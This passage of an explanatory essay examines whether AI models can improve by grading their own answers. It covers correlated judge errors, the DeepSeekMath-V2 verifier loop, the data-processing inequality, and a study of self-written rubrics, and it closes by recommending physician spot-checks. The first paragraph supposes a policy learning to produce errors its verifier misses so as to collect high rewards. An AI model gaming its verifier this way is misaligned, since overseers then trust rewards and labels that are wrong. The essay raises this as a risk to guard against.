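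The strongest objection to the cycle is that its checks may share errors. Kohli's nine judges, from seven companies, were equivalent to only about two independent votes, and repeated checks by one model are likely to be even more alike. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the verifier and the policy repeatedly start from each other's weights, so they could easily miss the same errors. If the policy learns to produce errors that the verifier misses, it will get high rewards, and the automatic labels will confirm those rewards.

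Human labels don't set an absolute limit on a verifier's accuracy either. In Huang and colleagues' review, GPT-5 found critical errors that human graders had missed. A verifier can therefore outperform human proof graders, at least when they can recognise an error once the verifier points it out. The argument is weaker for long-term medical effects, which a physician can't confirm by rereading the answer.

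The other objection is that a closed cycle gets no new information about the world. Information theory makes this precise with the *data-processing inequality*. If *W* is an unknown fact, *D* is everything the model learned from, and *Z* is anything the model later computes from *D* without outside help, then

I(*W*; *Z*) ≤ I(*W*; *D*)

*I* is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Further thinking can't reveal more about *W* than the original data did. Researchers found the link between aspirin and a rare, dangerous illness in children by studying patients. A model whose data contained no trace of that link could not discover it by grading its own answers.

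The inequality does not rule out progress, because a model may not have derived everything that its data implies. A theorem follows from its axioms, yet finding the proof can take an enormous amount of computation. Self-training is therefore most promising in mathematics. In medicine, it can make a model apply what it has learned more consistently, but it can't replace trials or patient records.

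*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) compares self-scoring with and without outside evidence. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote and scored its own rubrics for the subtasks of a larger task:

| Who wrote and scored the rubrics | Average success |
|---|---|
| Policy wrote and scored them | 72.26% |
| Kimi wrote them, policy scored them | 71.41% |
| Kimi wrote and scored them | 73.10% |
| Policy did both, after training its rubric writing on verified outcomes | 74.84% |

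The small policy outperformed the version that relied on Kimi, a frontier model, when it learned from verified successes and failures, but did slightly worse without them. Training it to write rubrics that merely spread the scores out made the results worse, so more varied scores didn't replace knowing which attempts had worked. The differences are small, but they suggest that a model doesn't need a stronger judge if it has reliable evidence from the task itself.

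A developer who automates the labelling should still collect some of that evidence in each round, for example by having physicians label a random sample of the answers that the automatic rule accepts.
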